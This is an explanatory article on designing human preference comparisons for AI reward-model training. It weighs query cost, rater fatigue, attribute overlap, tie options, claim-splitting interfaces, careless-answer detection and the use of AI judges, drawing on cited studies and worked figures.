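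On the reward-model test, active selection needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full set of about 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. If each selected answer is therefore worth 1.5 random ones, consistency would have to fall by about 18% to cancel the gain, according to the near-50:50 formula. This estimate is rough because test scores don't rise in proportion to information and the selected pairs are mostly far from 50:50. Because they are far from 50:50, human raters would probably find them easier than random pairs, at least when the responses are short enough to read in full.

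## Choosing queries with the rater in mind

A developer can avoid some of these losses by skipping queries that yield too little information for the effort they require, making queries easier to answer, detecting careless answers, or giving part of the work to AI models. In the response model, an easier query should raise consistency or lower the lapse rate. But most of these remedies also take time or lose information, sometimes more than they save.

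### Subtracting the cost of a query

One remedy changes only the selection rule. In the variant that Bıyık and colleagues describe, the software picks the query with the highest net value:

net value = expected information gain − cost of the query

Querying stops when even the best remaining query has a negative net value. The cost can represent the rater's time, the number of similar queries the rater has already seen, or how hard the query is to interpret.

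Suppose a developer can ask a lawyer to compare either two short emails or two long memos, and deducts 0.04 bits from a query's value for each minute of the lawyer's time.

| Query | Information gain | Time | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two emails | 0.30 bits | 1 minute | 0.04 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Two memos | 0.47 bits | 6 minutes | 0.24 bits | 0.23 bits |

The emails have the higher net value, even though the memos have the higher information gain. This ranking would reverse if the developer deducted less than 0.034 bits for each minute of the rater's time. For a lawyer who earns $400 an hour, deducting 0.04 bits a minute means valuing a bit at about $167. A developer with a fixed number of paid hours could avoid choosing a deduction by comparing information per minute, which is 0.30 bits for the emails and 0.08 for the memos.

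The cost term doesn't account for careless answers. If the lawyer lapses on 20% of memo comparisons, the expected gain falls from 0.47 bits to 0.29, and the net value falls to 0.05. A developer who subtracts reading time but assumes careful answers will still overrate comparisons of long texts.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that it is optimal to stop once even the best query has negative net value. As answers come in, the remaining queries become less informative on average, so a query that isn't worth its cost now is unlikely to become worthwhile later. But this reasoning depends on costs not falling, and the cost of tiring a rater falls after a rest. A negative net value at the end of a long session may therefore be a reason to let the rater rest rather than to end the project.

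The researchers tested the stopping rule only on simulated users. They assigned a lower cost to queries in which one feature differed much more than the others, because people may find such queries easier to interpret. They set the cost with 100 simulated users and then tried the rule on 100 new ones. In all four tasks, the rule came close to the best possible total of information minus cost. However, the simulated users chose by the same formula whether or not a query was easy to interpret, so the test can't show whether the cost term would help real people.

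Fatigue is harder to account for than reading time because it depends on earlier queries and makes later answers worse. The two memos might take six minutes and have little effect on later answers if the rater sees them at nine in the morning, but they might make the next ten answers unreliable if they come after 40 other comparisons. As calculated earlier, measuring a small loss in answer quality could take hundreds of thousands of answers.

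Researchers can instead assume how much fatigue affects raters. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, built a system that chooses a rater for each query based on past accuracy, mood and fatigue. It led to fewer labelling errors than a system that ignored mood and fatigue, though the trained models improved less. But Mortágua simulated the raters and assumed that fatigue worsened their performance by 2% or 4%, so a system that accounts for fatigue should do better. A developer working with real raters would have to find out both who is tired and how much fatigue affects their work.

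### Options that share attributes

Developers can also make a query easier by having its options differ in fewer ways. In choice experiments, researchers do this by giving both options the same level on some attributes, a technique called attribute overlap. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested it in a randomised trial with 3,320 Dutch adults, reported in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*. The survey had 21 choices between two health states, described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In some versions, three of these five attributes were the same for both options.

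Overlap made people's choices 30% more consistent and reduced the share who dropped out during the choices from 13.7% to 9.6%. Some versions with overlap also used colour, either to highlight the attributes that differed or to show worse health in darker purple. Overlap and colour together raised consistency by more than 60% and reduced dropout to between 7% and 8%.

By the near-50:50 formula in the previous section, a 30% rise in consistency makes each answer 69% more informative, which would make up for a loss of statistical efficiency of up to 41%. But each attribute differs in only 40% of the choices on average, so the researchers would learn 60% less about each one if nothing else changed. In practice, the loss should be smaller, because options that differ in fewer ways tend to split people more evenly, and each answer then carries more Fisher information. Overlap alone could therefore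 increase or reduce the information collected in this design.

If consistency rose by 60%, each answer would be worth about 2.6 times as much, which would offset even the full 60% loss. But part of that gain comes from colour, which researchers can use without overlap. Shades of purple alone reduced dropout to 9.8%, about as much as overlap alone did.

Overlap has another benefit that the consistency figure doesn't measure. People who base every choice on one attribute, as many did in Flynn and colleagues' study, have to consider something else when that attribute is the same for both options. In *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, Jonker, Donkers and colleagues report that people took three of the five attributes into account with overlap or colour coding alone, and four with both.

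Sawtooth Software's *How to Level Up Your Next Conjoint Analysis Project* reports that Chrzan and Yardley (2024) also found less error with overlap, though Sawtooth sells software that creates such designs. Health researchers already use overlap. Under the protocol *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, a global survey shows people only four of 14 attributes at a time and lets some of those four overlap.

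An AI developer could do something similar by editing one response to create the other. If two legal memos differ only in whether they advise the client to settle, the software can highlight the changed passages so the rater doesn't have to search for other differences. But the developer wouldn't learn how the rater weighs good advice against clear writing, the kind of trade-off that made some near-ties informative.

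### An option for ties

A rater who finds two responses equally good has to guess if there are only two buttons. To allow for a third, "about equal", Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold δ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

- P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))
- P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))
- P(about equal) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

The threshold represents the smallest difference that people notice. If δ = 0, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula is the ordinary one. The researchers set δ to 1, which gives these figures:

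| Difference in quality | A is better | About equal | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% |

If raters follow this model, the extra "about equal" button raises the Fisher information about the difference in quality by 15% when the responses are equally good, and by about 90% when the difference is 2. The gain is larger for the clearer choice because the share of "about equal" answers helps to show how strong the preference is.

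In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, users gave fewer wrong answers when they could choose "about equal". The option also stopped volume removal from giving its top score to pairs of identical movements. But the simulated users never chose "about equal" to avoid the effort of comparing the movements.

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether a "no opinion" option spares people from inventing an opinion or, as satisficing theory predicts, gives them an easy way out. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick and colleagues (2002) examined nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose the option more often if they had less education or put little effort into the survey, and more often on later questions. Leaving it out did not make answers less consistent over time. The researchers concluded that the option may hide real opinions without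 improving the data.

However, "about equal" is a judgement about the two responses, while "no opinion" may only mean that the person doesn't want to think about the question. The tie rates on Chatbot Arena suggest that many visitors used the tie button as intended.

The evidence from experts is less clear. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists to compare Chinese paintings on qualities such as brush technique and composition. Some specialists never declared a tie, while one declared ties in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties obscure real differences in quality. But ties give less information for ranking a specialist's favourites, so agreement could be somewhat lower even if every tie was sincere.

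Suppose the difference in quality is 2, and 20% of raters press "about equal" without reading. A developer who treats every answer as a real judgment will estimate the difference as about 1.4. The estimate would be the same if those raters had instead clicked at random on one of two buttons. The tie option therefore does little extra harm on such a pair unless it leads more raters to stop reading.

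Developers could also offer "equally good" and "I can't judge" as separate answers. If a rater comparing two legal memos can't tell whether a statute is still in force, the developer should send the memos to someone else instead of recording a tie.

### Splitting long texts into claims

For long responses, the rating interface can help raters find the differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each response into short claims. It shows less relevant claims in lighter grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Raters can still read the full texts.

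The researchers tested it with 160 people recruited online, each of whom judged five pairs with the new interface and five with a plain one. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the choice in Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Accuracy rose from 61.6% with the plain interface to 66.3% with the new one, and answers took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 people who were less than fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

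The new interface raised people's lead over chance from 11.6 points to 16.3. For queries near 50:50, the value of an answer grows with the square of this lead, so the value roughly doubled. An extra 18 seconds would then be worthwhile whenever a plain comparison takes more than about 19 seconds. The result is uncertain, however. If the true gain were only two points, a plain comparison would have to take at least 48 seconds for the extra time to be worthwhile.

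The test also doesn't cover the longest texts. Shi and colleagues used only ten pairs, and left out topics that need professional knowledge and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words. The interface might help more with comparing two legal memos, where readers can miss more, but splitting a legal argument into separate claims could hide how the claims fit together. The researchers consider the interface unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that it could lead people to skip reading the text as a whole.

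Another risk is that the interface makes all raters miss the same errors. If it fades the sentence that relies on a repealed statute, many of them may miss it, and their agreement will rise because they make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues found that answers varied less with the new interface, but this alone doesn't show that people read more carefully. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines between claims and 63% without the fading. With so few people, these differences are too small to show which feature matters.

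### Breaks and easy queries

Breaks and easier queries may help with fatigue, but there is less evidence for them. Jonker and colleagues inserted a few background questions after the seventh and fourteenth choices to make the survey less repetitive. *The Value of Preventative Dental Care* divided 30 choices into three sets of ten and gave each person one set. Neither study had a comparison group without these changes, so they can't show how much the changes helped.

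The information lost by mixing in easy queries is simpler to calculate. Suppose a selected query is worth two ordinary ones, and the developer replaces every fifth selected query with an ordinary, easier one. Each set of five queries is then worth nine ordinary ones instead of ten. To make up for the loss, the easier query would have to raise the value of the other four answers by 12.5%.

That seems a lot to expect from one easy query. But if the easier query has a known right answer, it also helps the developer estimate the lapse rate, which alone may justify the loss of information from asking it. Breaks avoid this loss, and their only cost is the rater's paid time.

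### Detecting careless answers

Repeating a query is the most common check in choice experiments, but researchers use the results in different ways. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* repeated a question that let participants choose either of two services or neither. Only 57.9% of answers were the same both times. If the two services were about equally popular, random answers would have matched about 45% of the time, assuming each option was chosen as often as it was in the study.

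The overall popularity of the three options hardly changed between the two rounds, even though more than 40% of individual answers did. A developer who checks only whether a model's win rate is stable could miss many random answers, because random answers also have a stable average.

The dental study also repeated a choice but kept the people who answered differently the second time. This seems sensible, since removing everyone who changes their answer on a near-tie would over-represent people with firm views.

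Researchers can also use the repeated choice to correct the average instead of removing people. The software package projoint does this for choice experiments, and its *Why Correct for Measurement Error?* promises "massive improvements in accuracy". In the earlier example, an error rate of 15% shrank a 20-point effect to 14 points, and dividing by 0.7 (1 − 2 × 0.15) restores the 20. The division removes the bias, but it does not restore the lost information, and it widens the margin of error, for example from 3 points to 4.3.

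Developers can also check whether a rater's answers are consistent. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the answers form a cycle, and at least one is inconsistent with the others. A rater who tosses a coin for all three pairs will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' study, between 0.1% and 4.5% of each specialist's sets of three were cycles. The check needs no extra queries if the selected pairs already include all three comparisons among some sets of three responses. However, it will never catch a rater who always picks the longer response, and an attentive rater can still produce a cycle when three responses are equally good.

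A query with an obvious winner helps detect a different problem, random answering. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* included one choice in which a treatment was clearly better than two others on every attribute. Someone who answers at random 20% of the time would still pass this test 87% of the time, either by paying attention or by guessing correctly. One such item can help estimate the lapse rate of a large group, but it provides little information about any individual.

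Researchers often treat very fast answers as careless. Shi and colleagues excluded people who spent less than ten seconds per response, while Zhao and colleagues' software made specialists look at each pair for at least ten seconds. A minimum time prevents instant clicks, but it doesn't ensure that raters read, and it removes the very fast answers that might have identified a careless rater.

The other use treats speed as a sign of a strong preference. In psychology's drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence for each option until one side reaches a limit, which happens sooner when one option is much better. A simple version implies that

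difference in quality ∝ (share choosing A − share choosing B) / average decision time

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Shen Li and colleagues, 2024) combined choices and response times in this way. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, its method learned preferences faster than one that used choices alone.

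Decision times are most useful for clear choices. At quality differences of 5 and 10, people pick the better option more than 99% of the time, so a few choices aren't enough to distinguish the two cases. But under the model, people decide about twice as fast at a difference of 10. Decision times help very little with near-ties, because the average decision at a difference of 0.2 is only about 0.3% faster than at 0.

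Long texts create a further problem, since most of the recorded time is reading time. If a rater spends six minutes reading two memos and then decides in two seconds, small variations in reading speed will hide any information in the decision time. Worse, under the formula, a rater who clicks after ten seconds would appear to have an extremely strong preference. A developer would need to remove careless answers before measuring preferences this way, but speed is one of the main ways to identify them.

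### Sharing the work with AI judges

Asking people about only some of the pairs also reduces the burden. In *CoAct*, a language model writes eight responses to a maths or physics question. The method treats the response with the most common final answer as better and the one with the rarest as worse. If the most common answer appears often enough, the model usually trains on this pair without asking anyone. If the eight responses disagree too much, the pair may go to an outside judge.

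The judge also receives some pairs on which the model is confident but the question looks unlike those the model has already answered correctly. In one test, the model chose wrongly in 83% to 87% of these pairs. Sending the judge only uncertain predictions would have missed these mistakes.

Adding the pairs that the model labelled itself raised its score on school maths problems from 36.4% to 41.2%. The paper describes a collaboration between people and AI, but the outside judge in its main experiments was OpenAI's GPT-5, which also had the correct answers. So these experiments can't show how people would cope with the selected pairs. The questions also had right answers, unlike most preference queries.

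A theorem in the paper gives a rough value for the cheaper labels:

equivalent number of correct labels = AI labels × (1 − 2 × error rate)²

By this formula, 1,000 AI labels are worth 360 correct ones if 20% are wrong, but only 40 if 40% are wrong. This supports sending the hardest pairs to people, if people judge them more accurately than the AI does. The formula also assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't cover an AI judge that consistently prefers longer responses.

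Beck describes a study with human labellers that compared the cost and quality of labels for satellite images. Using the AI model's reports of uncertainty reduced the need for experts. But deciding what a satellite image shows is more objective than choosing the better of two responses. The savings on expert labels also don't show whether experts can stay attentive when they see only the difficult cases.

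Giving the easy comparisons to an AI judge makes the remaining work harder on average. Suppose 20 of 100 comparisons are near-ties, and the AI judge takes 70 of the clear ones. People then make only 30 comparisons, but two-thirds of them are near-ties instead of one-fifth. They face no more hard queries in total, and the shorter job may be less tiring. But if a developer uses the time saved to send them more queries of the same kind, they could spend a full day on mostly near-ties. A lapse rate measured on ordinary work might then underestimate how often they lapse.

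Developers could instead ask people to check the AI's choice, but this may tempt raters to save effort in a new way. In another of Beck's studies, people were less likely to correct labels presented as AI-generated when they had to supply the right value themselves. People who were more sceptical of AI made more accurate corrections. If raters have to explain why they overrule an AI judge but can accept its choice with one click, some will accept choices they disagree with. Hiding the AI's choice until the rater has answered would avoid this.

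A developer can also send people a random tenth of the pairs that the AI judge would otherwise settle. In the example, this adds seven clear comparisons to the 30 and reduces the share of near-ties from 67% to 54%. The raters have 23% more comparisons to make, but their answers help the developer find cases where the AI judge is confident and people disagree with it.
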